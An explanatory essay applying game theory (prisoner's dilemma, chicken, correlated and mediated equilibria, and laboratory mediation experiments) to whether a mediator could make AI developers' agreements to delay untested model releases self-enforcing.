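# Can a trusted mediator make safety cooperation between AI developers self-enforcing?

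## What is the dilemma between AI developers, and what would a mediator add?

In game theory, a mediator is a third party that players may use or ignore. Game theorists have studied mediators since the 1970s because an outsider with no power to compel anyone can sometimes help people or firms reach an outcome that they all prefer but none could secure alone. The idea applies to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Each may want every company to test its systems thoroughly before release, but a company that takes the time when its rivals do not stands to lose customers and influence. If the companies let a mediator make their release decisions, it could hold back one company's system on the condition that it was also holding back the others'.

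In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of two parties who each gain by letting the other down, but who both lose when both do so.

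Appeals to conscience have done little to counter this pressure. Nicholas Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with technological catastrophe, called on all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. By June 2026, the AI company Anthropic was saying that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A mediator would have to ensure that this condition was met.

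In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say a company cooperates when it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. This includes testing for safety and being willing to delay a release until the company has established that the system is safe. A company that invests less than that is defecting. Cooperating companies still compete for customers and research results. *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI's summary of the same research, gives an example of defection in which a company fears that a competitor will reach the market first, so it relies on limited in-house tests and releases a high-performing image-recognition model before its engineers have finished evaluating it.

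### A release decision as a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each finished a new model, and the models are about equally capable. The developers have worked out a set of joint safety tests, which neither model has yet passed. Each developer must either hold its release until its model passes (cooperate) or release at once (defect). It chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives each developer's payoff for each outcome, with A's first.

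| | B holds (cooperates) | B releases (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds (cooperates)** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **A releases (defects)** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers come from the prisoner's dilemma that Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz use in *Group Dominant Strategies* to introduce their work on mediators. They are illustrative and stand for everything a developer cares about, including its share of the damage from an unsafe system. We can interpret them using the analysis by Askell and colleagues. A developer that releases alone gets 6 because an early lead can bring a larger share of the market, users who find it hard to switch, and first claim on scarce hardware, data and staff. The developer that waited gets 0 because it loses those advantages and is still exposed to any harm from its rival's untested model. If both release at once, their competitive positions are about the same as if both had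 waited, but both systems are riskier, so each gets 1 instead of 4.

If B holds, A gets 4 by holding and 6 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by holding and 1 by releasing. Releasing is therefore better for A whatever B does, which game theorists call being strictly dominant. (A weakly dominant choice is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better.) The table is symmetrical, so releasing is strictly dominant for B too. Both release and get 1 each, although each would get 4 if both held.

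Greater trust between the developers would not make them cooperate. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold. Holding is worth 4*p* to A, which gets 4 if B holds and nothing otherwise. Releasing gets A 6 if B holds and 1 otherwise, so it is worth 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 5*p*. Releasing is therefore better by 1 + *p*, which is positive for every *p*. Askell and colleagues put high trust first among five factors that favour cooperation, and trust can be enough in the wider class of problems they consider, which includes cases where a company would cooperate if it expected the others to. But in a strict prisoner's dilemma like this one, a developer gains the most from betraying its rival when it trusts that rival completely. Promises fail for the same reason, because they do not change the payoffs.

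A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Joint release is the only one of the four cells that qualifies. A developer that switches from joint release to holding sees its payoff drop from 1 to 0. From joint holding, either developer gains 2 by switching to release, and where only one developer holds, that developer gains 1 by switching. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz note that joint release is still unstable in another sense, because both developers would gain by leaving it together.

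An agreement is self-enforcing when keeping it is each party's best choice, even with no court or police to enforce it. A bare agreement between two developers to hold back their releases is not self-enforcing, because each would do best to sign it and then release. To make it self-enforcing, someone has to change the game so that each developer does best to hold back if the other does.

The dilemma doesn't depend on these particular numbers. T is the payoff to a lone defector (6 here), R the payoff to each player for joint cooperation (4), P the payoff to each for joint defection (1), and S the payoff to a lone cooperator (0). Whenever T > R > P > S, defecting is strictly dominant, and joint defection leaves both players worse off than joint cooperation. Whether real developers' payoffs follow that order is disputed. In the model behind UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor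 speed over safety*, firms shift resources from safety to speed as more rivals enter. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks the game theory is less simple than the people who use it suppose, and defends a pause in which one company stops training but resumes if nobody follows.

### The usual remedies

Law is the most direct way to change the game. A penalty of more than 2 for releasing an untested model would bring A's payoff of 6 below 4 and its payoff of 1 below 0, so holding would become the dominant choice. Felstead judged an act of Congress the cleanest route to a coordinated pause but the least likely in the near term. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined legislation that would include testing, auditing and speed limits on AI that improves itself, but an outline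 does not impose penalties. Regulators also have to understand a system well enough to judge its risk, and companies can move to another country. Askell and colleagues point out that a company can pay damages only up to what it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit may be too weak a deterrent where the harm would be catastrophic.

Repeated interaction can deter a release, as a penalty would. If A and B expect to face the same choice many times, each can hold today to earn the other's cooperation tomorrow, and can respond to a release by releasing too. Askell and colleagues accept that a real race would involve many interactions, so one-shot examples tend to make the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are. They also say that repetition would fail if progress came in a sudden leap, because the first company to make it might be years ahead of the next best system and have little reason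 to fear retaliation. The most important release would then be the one closest to a one-shot game.

The remaining remedy is money. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* describes a third party whose only tool is a credible promise to pay players for certain outcomes. Such promises can bring about an outcome free of charge only if it is already a Nash equilibrium. Joint holding is not, so the third party would have to pay each developer at least 2 to match the 6 it could get by releasing alone, for a total of at least 4 each time the scheme succeeded. The developers could avoid the need for outside money by each promising to pay the other slightly more than 2 for holding. If both held, the payments would cancel. If one released alone, it would owe its rival enough to reduce its 6 to less than 4. But the promises would have to be enforceable, because a developer that has just released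 alone will pay only if someone can force it to.

A mediator, as Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz define it, has much less power than a legislature. It cannot design a new game, force anyone to act, extract payments or forbid a choice. They set these limits because a mediator that could watch every move and levy unlimited fines could bring about any outcome, but almost no real situation has one. Without a mediator, A can only hold or release. Even where there is no law, the time horizon is short and nobody will pay, a mediator can give A another choice, which is to hold only if B does.

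### Mediators that advise and mediators that act

Whether a mediator can supply that missing choice depends on which of two arrangements the word refers to. An advising mediator recommends an action to each player but leaves the choice to the player. The mediator in *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) is of this type, and players may follow its suggestions or use them in some other way. This is close to the everyday sense of the word, in which a diplomat or labour mediator carries messages and proposals between parties and can influence them only by persuasion.

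An acting mediator chooses the action of every player that has committed, meaning that it has handed that choice to the mediator. Tennenholtz compares such mediators to brokers in a market and routers in a communication network, which already carry out other people's decisions for them. AI researchers also use the term this way. *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests of cooperation among AI language models, defines a mediator in its instructions as "an entity that plays actions on behalf of delegating players". Players can refuse an acting mediator, just as they can refuse an adviser, but once they commit, they no longer choose for themselves.

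If a mediator only advises both developers to hold, A still gets 6 by releasing and 4 by holding, so it releases. This is why the theory of advice that Robert Aumann, Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges developed does not resolve the dilemma in this game. A mediator that acts for the developers follows a plan, which is a published rule that specifies what it will do for each possible set of committed players. In the plan that Tennenholtz gives for these payoffs, drawing on his work with Dov Monderer, the mediator holds for both developers if both commit, and releases for a developer that commits alone. A developer that commits therefore never holds while its rival releases, so the rival cannot profit from its caution.

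Current proposals for AI do not always make clear whether the third party would be an adviser or an acting mediator. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants each company to give outside evaluators employee-like access so they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Their reports could strengthen a law or help a rival decide when to retaliate. But the reports alone would not change the payoffs in the table, and the company would still decide whether to release. Felstead discusses a scheme in which each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses. That auditor is an acting mediator if the labs have given it the power to stop a release, and an adviser if it only announces that a pause is due.

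Whether such a mediator could help AI developers depends on whether the mechanism works and on what we would have to trust. For it to work, handing over the choice must make joint caution each developer's best option under the industry's conditions, with more than two companies and uncertain payoffs. Companies must also be able to hand over that choice. The theory assumes a reliable mediator that carries out its plan exactly. A real one would need to know whether each developer had truly committed, and have enough control over the release that a developer could not reclaim its decision once the mediator was holding back its rival's model.

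## Can a mediator that only gives advice produce cooperation?

AI developers could accept a mediator that only advises more easily than one that acts for them, because they would keep control of their own releases. But in the prisoner's dilemma described above, advice alone cannot get either developer to hold. Comparing it with a game in which advice does help shows why.

### Private advice in a game of chicken

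Suppose two untested releases at once would do so much damage that each developer would rather hold than release if its rival releases. The payoffs might then look like this, again with A's first.

| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A releases** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this game chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The numbers come from an example that Robert Aumann published in 1974, which Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, use to open their review of the work that followed from it. (Aumann gave each player a third action, which the table leaves out.)

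Neither choice is dominant, because each developer does best to release if the other holds and to hold if the other releases. In two Nash equilibria, one developer releases and gets 7 while the other holds and gets 2. In a third, each developer holds with probability 2/3 and releases with probability 1/3. Each gets 14/3 on average, or about 4.67, and one time in nine they both release and get nothing.

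A mediator can improve on the random equilibrium. It draws one of three cards with equal probability: "both hold", "only A releases" and "only B releases". It then tells each developer only that developer's own instruction. If A hears "release", it knows B has heard "hold", so A gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. If A hears "hold", the card is equally likely to be "both hold" or "only B releases". Obeying is then worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and releasing is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. A does best to obey in both cases, and so does B. Each gets (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5 on average.

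The advice has to be private. If the mediator showed both developers the card "both hold", each would expect its rival to hold, so it would release to get 7. When A is told to hold, it does so because B may have been told to release.

Even in this game, advice cannot get both developers the full payoff of 6. The mediator can raise the probability of "both hold" to 1/2 and give the other two cards 1/4 each, which brings the average payoff to 5.25. A developer that hears "hold" then expects 14/3 whether or not it obeys. If "both hold" were any more likely, that developer would do better by disobeying. Forges and Ray's formula for games of this kind confirms that 5.25 is the most the two can average.

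Game theorists call advice of this kind, which everyone does best to follow, a correlated equilibrium. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that the mediator recommends action *a* to A and *b* to B, and let *u*(*a*, *b*) be A's payoff when they take those actions. Then for every action *a* that the mediator might recommend to A, and every alternative *a*′,

Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) *u*(*a*′, *b*),

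where the sums run over B's possible actions. The same must hold for B. Every Nash equilibrium meets these conditions, so a correlated equilibrium always exists.

The simplest use for advice is to choose between equilibria that the players already have. Two developers might each prefer their own safety test but care most about using the same one. A mediator can settle which test they use by tossing a coin in front of them, because neither gains by ignoring the result if it expects the other to follow it. People do not always take such advice, though. Forges and Ray describe an experiment by Duffy and Feltovich in which subjects playing the game of chicken followed about 75% of recommendations that were in their interest to follow and 53% of those that were not. In another experiment, subjects became less willing to follow a recommendation as the payoffs grew more unequal.

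### Advice based on private information

So far both developers have known everything relevant about the game, but in practice each may know things that its rival does not, such as how its model did in internal tests. Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges extended Aumann's idea to cover this. In their version, each player privately reports what it knows to the mediator, which uses the reports to choose a private recommendation for each player. The result is a communication equilibrium if each player does best by reporting honestly and then obeying, provided that the others do the same. That condition is demanding because a player also must not be able to gain by lying and then disregarding the recommendation it receives.

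Players could communicate in countless other ways, with many rounds of messages, coded language or deliberate vagueness, but the revelation principle makes it unnecessary to examine them all. It states that if any system of communication can produce an outcome, a mediator can produce the same outcome by collecting honest reports and issuing recommendations that players obey. According to *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021), Myerson gave the principle its most general form for one-shot games in 1982, and Forges extended it to games with several stages in 1986, in *An Approach to Communication Equilibrium*. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that the extension can fail under a stricter standard, which requires players to act rationally even after events that should never happen in equilibrium. A mediator may then need an extra kind of message, such as a promise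 to ignore whatever a player reports next. This difficulty does not arise when developers make a single, simultaneous release decision.

### Why advice fails in the prisoner's dilemma

Return to the original payoffs: 4 each if both developers hold, 1 each if both release, and 6 and 0 if only one releases. Suppose a mediator sometimes advises A to hold. Let *x* be the probability that it advises both developers to hold, and *y* the probability that it advises A to hold and B to release. If B follows its advice, the two possible responses to "hold" contribute these amounts to A's expected payoff:

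- obeying: 4*x* + 0*y*
- releasing instead: 6*x* + 1*y*

Releasing is better by 2*x* + *y*. A correlated equilibrium requires that A lose nothing by obeying, so 2*x* + *y* must be zero or less. Probabilities cannot be negative, so *x* and *y* must both be zero, and the mediator never advises A to hold. The same argument applies to B. The only advice that both developers would follow is to release, which they would have done without the mediator.

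The same result holds in any prisoner's dilemma, because A's gain from disobeying is (T − R)*x* + (P − S)*y* and both brackets are positive.

A more sophisticated adviser would not help either. *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information* (Gerardi, 2000) describes Forges and Myerson's general result that, when players have no private information about the game, the outcomes they can reach through any form of communication are exactly the correlated equilibria. This result already assumes a reliable and impartial mediator, so it applies to even the best adviser. Private information does not change the conclusion as long as each developer is still better off releasing, whatever the two of them know. Advice can change only A's beliefs about B's action or about the facts, and A prefers to release under all of them. Forges' mediator therefore cannot make cooperation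 a dominant strategy in this game, or even an equilibrium.

As in the prisoner's dilemma, advice adds nothing in a standard model of rival firms in which each chooses how much to produce, demand is linear and each firm's cost per extra unit is constant. Forges and Ray cite a proof by Liu that the only correlated equilibrium in this model is the Nash equilibrium that the firms would have reached without a mediator.

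Forges and Ray note that when each player has only two possible actions, as in the release decision, committing to follow advice before hearing it achieves no more than ordinary advice. Moulin and Vial proposed this kind of arrangement in 1978. Each player either commits to a random device that will choose its action or chooses for itself. It can help when players have more actions. In an example that Forges and Ray reproduce, each player has three, and players get 3 each on their own and an average of 4 if both commit. In the release decision, if B is bound by the device whether or not A has committed, A can decline to commit, release and collect 6. An acting mediator avoids this by making its treatment of B depend on whether A has committed, as the next section explains.

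### Choices that come in sequence

The impossibility proof assumes that neither developer can react to what the other has done. If the developers choose in sequence and the mediator controls the order, advice can support cooperation. Nishihara showed in 1997 that players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma could cooperate if they did not know the order of play but could recognise and respond to an earlier defection. *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (Salcedo, 2012) shows how a mediator could create these conditions with private recommendations.

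Salcedo's example is the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name. A prosecutor offers each of two suspects a lighter sentence for confessing. The suspects hire the same lawyer, who attends both negotiations. They instruct him to advise each of them to stay silent unless the other has already confessed, in which case he must advise confessing. He may tell them nothing else. A suspect who hears "stay silent" knows that nobody has confessed yet, but not whether the other has already faced the same choice.

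The scheme works with the payoffs in the running example. The mediator visits A and B in random order, with each equally likely to be first. It advises the first developer to hold. If the first holds, it advises the second to hold too, and if the first releases, it advises the second to release. Suppose the mediator tells A to hold, and B is following its advice. If A holds, both hold and A gets 4. If A releases, it is equally likely to be first or second. If A is first, B learns of the release and releases too, so A gets 1. If A is second, B has already held, so A gets 6. Releasing therefore gives A an average of (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5, which is less than 4. B's threat to release is credible because a developer whose rival has already released gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding.

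In general, an even chance of going first is enough if the gain from defecting alone (T − R) is no greater than the loss from joint defection (R − P). Here the gain is 2 and the loss is 3, so each developer need only believe that it has at least a 2/5 chance of going first. A developer that knew it was second would release, since its rival could no longer respond.

Salcedo also proves that sequential advice can achieve any outcome that players could reach in a single interaction without binding themselves or paying each other. But the mediator must control when each developer decides, observe what it does and keep the order secret, and each decision must be final. A developer can rarely take back a release, but one that holds on Monday can still release on Tuesday, perhaps after learning that its rival can no longer respond. Some outside constraint, such as a release window that closes, would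 have to make holding irreversible. Cooperation is also only an equilibrium, not a dominant strategy, because if A expects B to ignore the mediator and release, A should release too.

### A mediator without the power to enforce

Advice can also help when two sides can't agree because each conceals its strength. In *Mediation and Peace* (2015), Hörner, Morelli and Squintani studied two countries that dispute a resource and can either divide it or fight over it. They compared a mediator, who can only recommend a division, with an arbitrator, who can impose one on countries that have agreed to take part. They proved that the best mediator prevents as many wars as the arbitrator.

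*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) uses a version of this model with simple numbers. Two parties have 100 to divide. Each is strong or weak with equal probability, and knows only its own strength. If they fight, 30 is lost. Parties of equal strength then get 35 each, while a strong party facing a weak one gets all 70. A strong party that knows nothing about its opponent's strength expects (35 + 70)/2 = 52.5 from fighting, so it will refuse an equal split of 50 each.

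The mediator asks each party in private how strong it is, and responds according to a rule that both know in advance.

| Reports | Mediator's response |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 70 for the strong party and 30 for the weak with probability 5/8, otherwise 50 each |
| Both strong | Recommends 50 each with probability 1/2, otherwise walks out, and they fight |

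A strong party that receives a recommendation of 50 cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. If everyone has been honest, the probability that the opponent is strong is 4/7. Fighting is then worth (4/7 × 35) + (3/7 × 70) = 50, so the strong party is willing to accept. If it knew that its opponent was weak, it would fight for 70. The mediator's threat to walk out gives weak parties a reason to be honest. A weak party that claims to be strong will sometimes get a larger share, but it also risks a fight with a strong opponent that would leave it with nothing. With these probabilities, it expects 43.75 whether it lies or tells the truth. When everyone is honest and accepts the recommendations, a fight breaks out only if both parties are strong and the mediator walks out, so the parties avoid a fight seven times in eight.

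Direct talks cannot always match this, because a weak party would have to admit its weakness to the opponent who could exploit it. Hörner and colleagues found that for some combinations of the cost of war and the share of strong parties, a confidential mediator produces strictly more peace than one or two rounds of direct communication. This result requires the mediator to be unbiased and able to commit to walking out even when it could still broker a deal. Without that commitment, mediation may be no better than direct talks. Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for mediation in a similar model where each side concealed its cost of war rather than its chance of winning.

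This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because neither party in this model can take advantage of the other's acceptance. If one rejects the recommendation, both fight, and the other is no worse off for having accepted. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that ignores the advice gains when its rival follows it. The model therefore fits developers that fail to agree on a slowdown because each is hiding how far ahead it is. A confidential adviser might find terms that both would accept, but if either could still gain by breaking them, advice alone would not be enough to sustain the agreement.

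### A laboratory test

Casella and colleagues tested the theory on 144 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College, in 12 sessions of 12 people. In half the sessions each subject had a 1/2 chance of being strong in any round, and in the other half a 1/3 chance. The computer paired subjects anonymously and formed new pairs each round, so nobody could build a reputation. After ten practice rounds without communication, each session compared three arrangements:

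- In the direct treatment, which lasted 20 rounds, the two subjects sent each other a message claiming to be strong or weak, or stayed silent, and then each demanded 30, 50 or 70 or walked out.
- In the computer treatment, also 20 rounds, they sent the same messages privately to a computer that ran the optimal mediation program. The program stayed on a screen in the room throughout. Each subject then accepted or rejected the computer's recommendation.
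- In the human treatment, which lasted 30 rounds, subjects took turns as the mediator and followed no set program.

Half the sessions ran the direct treatment before the computer treatment and half ran it after, so that experience would not favour either.

Mediation made people more honest but did not make them fight less. The table shows how often weak subjects admitted they were weak and how often pairs avoided a fight. The last row shows how often pairs would avoid a fight if everyone were honest and accepted the computer's recommendations.

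| | 1/2 chance of being strong | 1/3 chance of being strong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak subjects honest, direct | 31% | 30% |
| Weak subjects honest, computer | 57% | 64% |
| Peace, direct | 57% | 49% |
| Peace, computer | 55% | 46% |
| Peace, human mediator | 50% | 40% |
| Peace, computer, in theory | 87.5% | 77.8% |

The small differences between direct talks and the computer were not statistically significant. Human mediators did worse than either. This is less surprising, because they had no training and no reputation to protect, and the other subjects could not predict what they would do.

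Part of the explanation is that the theory describes only the most peaceful equilibrium. Casella and colleagues calculated the other equilibria for the same computer program and found that they ranged from almost no peace to the theoretical maximum. Nothing in the program leads players to the most peaceful one. Of the 72 subjects in the sessions with a 1/2 chance of being strong, only five always behaved as that equilibrium requires.

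That equilibrium is also fragile. When everyone is honest, a strong party expects exactly 50 from fighting, so any doubt about a recommendation of 50 is enough to make it refuse. Casella and colleagues proved that if either type of player lies at all, however rarely, a strong party that reported honestly should reject every equal split. A mediator's advantage over direct talks comes from concealing the opponent's strength, but that concealment also makes the arrangement this sensitive to lying. Strong subjects who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of the equal splits they received, which is fewer than the theory predicts but still a substantial share.

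Fragile concealment cannot fully explain why peace was less common than predicted. With a 1/3 chance of being strong, the optimal program conceals nothing, and peace still fell far short of the prediction. In that version, many strong subjects claimed to be weak or stayed silent, then rejected the computer's recommendation. This reduced their earnings little or not at all. In both versions, more than 90% of strong subjects and 64% of weak ones earned within 5% of the most they could have earned given how the others played. Their choices were far from random, but small departures from the best response caused a lot of conflict.

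Companies with lawyers and much at stake might play more carefully than students earning an average of $28, but the optimal program would still have multiple equilibria and no margin for lying. Casella and colleagues suggest changing the program so that players strictly prefer to be honest and accept. In the version with a 1/2 chance of being strong, for example, a mediator that gave up concealment would lower the theoretical frequency of peace from 87.5% to 80%, but strong parties would still accept an equal split even if others occasionally lied. An adviser to AI developers would face the same trade-off if it relied on each company's reports about its own progress.

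## How does a mediator that acts for its clients make cooperation the best choice?

A mediator that acts for developers only has to make committing worthwhile, because a developer has no further choice to make once it has committed. An adviser, by contrast, must make each recommendation worth following after the developer has heard it.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) set out the theory in *Strong mediated equilibrium*. Each player can send the mediator a message from a fixed list, or send nothing and play for itself. The players who send messages are the committed players, and *C* is the set of them. The mediator's plan specifies what it will do on their behalf for every possible *C* and every combination of messages its members could send. The plan may use chance and may link different clients' actions, for instance by tossing a coin to decide which of two clients releases first. A player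 outside *C* keeps every action it had in the original game.

Under this definition, a player cannot pretend to commit and then act for itself, as Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) note in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A developer can therefore betray its rival only by declining to sign. Ivanov and colleagues trained learning programs to play games with a mediator. In their version, a commitment lasts for a set number of moves, and longer commitments gave the mediator more power. A developer's commitment would have to last for as long as the mediator was holding back its rival's model.

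If every player does best to commit when all the others do, the result is a mediated equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that a mediator can produce any such equilibrium by accepting only one message, "I commit". The mediator can write into its plan any other messages the players would have sent in equilibrium. This also gives players fewer ways to deviate, because they can no longer commit and then send an unexpected message.

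### The plan in the running example

In the release decision, the mediator publishes the plan introduced earlier. If both developers commit, it holds both models, and if only one commits, it releases that developer's model. Each developer now has three options instead of two. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz give the resulting payoffs, with A's payoff listed first.

| | B holds | B releases | B commits |
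|---|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| **A releases** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A commits** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

The four cells at the top left are the original game. If only B commits, the mediator has just one client, so it releases B's model. Each developer then gets 1 if A releases, while A gets 0 if it holds. If both developers commit, each gets 4.

Committing is better for A than holding, whatever B does. A gets 6 instead of 4 if B holds, 1 instead of 0 if B releases, and 4 instead of 0 if B commits, so committing strictly dominates holding. Committing only weakly dominates releasing, because both give A 6 if B holds and 1 if B releases, and committing is better only if B commits, when A gets 4 instead of 1. The same is true in any prisoner's dilemma, because committing gains R − P over releasing when the rival commits and makes no difference otherwise.

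Trusting B more now makes committing more attractive to A, whereas in the original game it only made releasing more tempting. If A thinks B will commit with probability *q*, A's expected payoff is 3*q* higher from committing than from releasing, so committing is better for A if there is even a slight chance that B will commit.

The plan works because the mediator can punish a developer that stays out. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) compares intermediaries that can coordinate a punishment for players who opt out with intermediaries that cannot. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation survives only with an intermediary that can punish. An intermediary without that power is like Moulin and Vial's random device, which would leave B bound to cooperate even after A had opted out.

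In many games, punishing an outsider hurts the mediator's own clients. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) gives the example of people reserving places at restaurants, where overbooking means that some of them do not eat. A mediator that wants to punish an outsider sends all its clients to the restaurant he has chosen, so he may well go hungry, but the clients may too. In the prisoner's dilemma, punishing the outsider does not hurt the client. When only one company signs, the mediator releases that company's model, which is what the company would have done for itself and also the worst the mediator can do to its rival. The harm falls on the public, since the mediator's plan for making both companies cautious includes releasing an untested model if one of them refuses to sign.

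A mediated equilibrium need not be fair. If the intermediary can punish, Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg require only that each player expect at least what it could guarantee itself against hostile opponents, which is 1 in the running example. Suppose that when both developers commit, the mediator releases A's model alone with probability 3/4 and holds both models with probability 1/4. A would expect (3/4 × 6) + (1/4 × 4) = 5.5, and B would expect 1. B would gain nothing by leaving, because the mediator would then release A's model anyway. Joint commitment would still be an equilibrium, though a poor one for B and for safety. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg worry about this power in the hands of cartels and trading platforms. Developers would need to agree on the plan before they signed.

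### When nobody signs

The mediated game has a second Nash equilibrium, in which both developers ignore the mediator and release. If B releases, A gets 1 whether it commits or releases, so it has no reason to commit. There are no other equilibria, because holding is never a best choice. If there is any chance that B will commit, A's best choice is to commit, which makes committing B's best choice too.

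In practice, a mediator with a sound plan and a perfect reputation could still have no clients, and neither developer would have made a mistake. This situation is easier to escape than the original prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer has a positive reason to release. Here a developer merely lacks a reason to sign, and it is no worse off if it signs alone.

That last point holds only if committing doesn't itself lower a developer's payoff. Suppose it lowers the payoff by 0.3, because of legal fees and the risk of letting an outsider near the developer's model. Committing then beats releasing only if 3*q* is more than 0.3, so A must think B is more than 10% likely to commit. Committing no longer weakly dominates releasing, and a developer that expects its rival to stay out strictly prefers to stay out too. A risk that the mediator will make mistakes would lower the payoff from committing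 in the same way.

Signing in sequence removes the bad equilibrium. Suppose A can commit to the mediator first, publicly and irrevocably. B then gets 4 by committing, 1 by releasing and 0 by holding, so it commits. A can foresee this, so it expects 4 from signing and 1 from leaving the mediator unused. Even if B released, A would still get 1, the same as without the mediator, whereas it would get 0 if it had simply held its model. A cost of 0.3 would not change either developer's choice, provided A is confident that B understands its own interests.

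A promise of payment can have the same effect. Because joint commitment, unlike joint holding in the original game, is a Nash equilibrium, the mediator can secure it without paying anything. Suppose the mediator promises 0.1 to any developer that commits alone. Committing then gives A 6.1 instead of 6 if B holds, 1.1 instead of 1 if B releases, and 4 instead of 1 if B commits. Committing is now strictly dominant, so both developers commit and the mediator pays neither of them. If signing cost 0.3, a promise of 0.4 would have the same effect. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz prove a general result about mediators that can both act for players and promise them payments. In games where all players have the same options and those who choose the same option always get the same payoff, such a mediator can secure the outcome that is best for the worst-off player without paying anything, provided that it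 can see what outsiders do.

### Other games, and groups that leave together

Monderer and Tennenholtz also proved that every symmetric game has a mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. A game is symmetric if the players have the same options and swapping two players swaps their payoffs. Let *V* be the highest total that *n* players can reach. If all of them commit, the mediator can choose an outcome worth *V* and assign the roles at random, so that each player expects *V*/*n*. No player can guarantee itself more than *V*/*n* by staying out, because by symmetry every player could then do the same, and the total would exceed *V*. The minimax theorem, a standard result about games of pure conflict, then implies that the mediator has a response, possibly a random one, that keeps a lone outsider to *V*/*n* or less.

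In the game of chicken from the previous section, a mediator that only gave advice could get the developers no more than 5.25 each on average. A mediator that acts for them, using the same plan as before, can get them 6 each. Suppose B commits to the mediator. If A also commits, the mediator holds both models, and A gets 6. If A releases its model instead, the mediator releases B's model too, and A gets 0. If A holds its model without committing, the mediator releases B's model, and A gets 2. A therefore commits if it expects B to commit.

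But in chicken the threat hurts the client. If A releases, the mediator releases B's model too, and B gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get if the mediator held the model. Committing is also no longer dominant, because if A expects B to release without signing, A gets 2 by holding and 0 by committing. B would have to be sure that the mediator would carry out a threat that harmed B, and confident enough that A would participate to accept the risk.

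In a mediated equilibrium, no player gains by leaving alone, but several might gain by leaving together. In a strong mediated equilibrium, no group of players can make all its members better off by leaving. Joint commitment in the running example meets this standard because no outcome gives both developers more than 4. Joint release does not, since both would gain by signing together.

With more players, a group that leaves together is harder to deter than a single player, because each departure also takes a client from the mediator. Peleg and Procaccia, in *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, illustrate this with an election in which five voters choose among four candidates and the candidate with the most votes wins. The voters can let a mediator cast their votes honestly. If one voter leaves, the mediator casts the other four votes for that voter's least favourite candidate, so nobody gains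 by leaving alone. Suppose the honest winner has only two votes, and the other three voters all rank that candidate last. If those three leave together and vote for the same alternative, the mediator's two remaining votes can't defeat it.

According to Tennenholtz's summary, he and Monderer proved that every "balanced" symmetric game has a strong mediated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Balanced roughly means that the players can divide what they produce together so that no group would do better on its own. They also proved that symmetric games in general have an optimal equilibrium that resists groups of up to *k* players whenever *k*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*) divides the number of players. With four identical developers, the theorem covers any pair that might leave together, because 2! = 2 divides 4, but not groups of three, because 3! = 6 does not. Some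 four-player games have an equilibrium that resists groups of three, and others do not.

### What the mediator needs to know

The plan in the running example depends only on who has committed, so the mediator does not need to know whether an outsider is holding or releasing. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz call such a mediator uninformed. An informed mediator also sees what the outsiders do and can adapt its response. Peleg and Procaccia make the same distinction. Under their definitions, to deter a group from leaving, an uninformed mediator needs a single response that works against everything the group might then do, while an informed mediator can use a different response for each action.

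In the running example, information adds nothing to deterrence, but it would let the mediator treat cautious outsiders less harshly. An informed mediator could hold a lone client's model whenever the outsider was also holding, so that a cautious developer that refused to sign would get 4 instead of 0. Joint commitment would still be an equilibrium, but committing would no longer be weakly dominant, because a developer that expected its rival to hold without signing would get 4 by committing and 6 by releasing. Giving cautious outsiders 0 is therefore part of what makes signing safe to recommend whatever the rival does.

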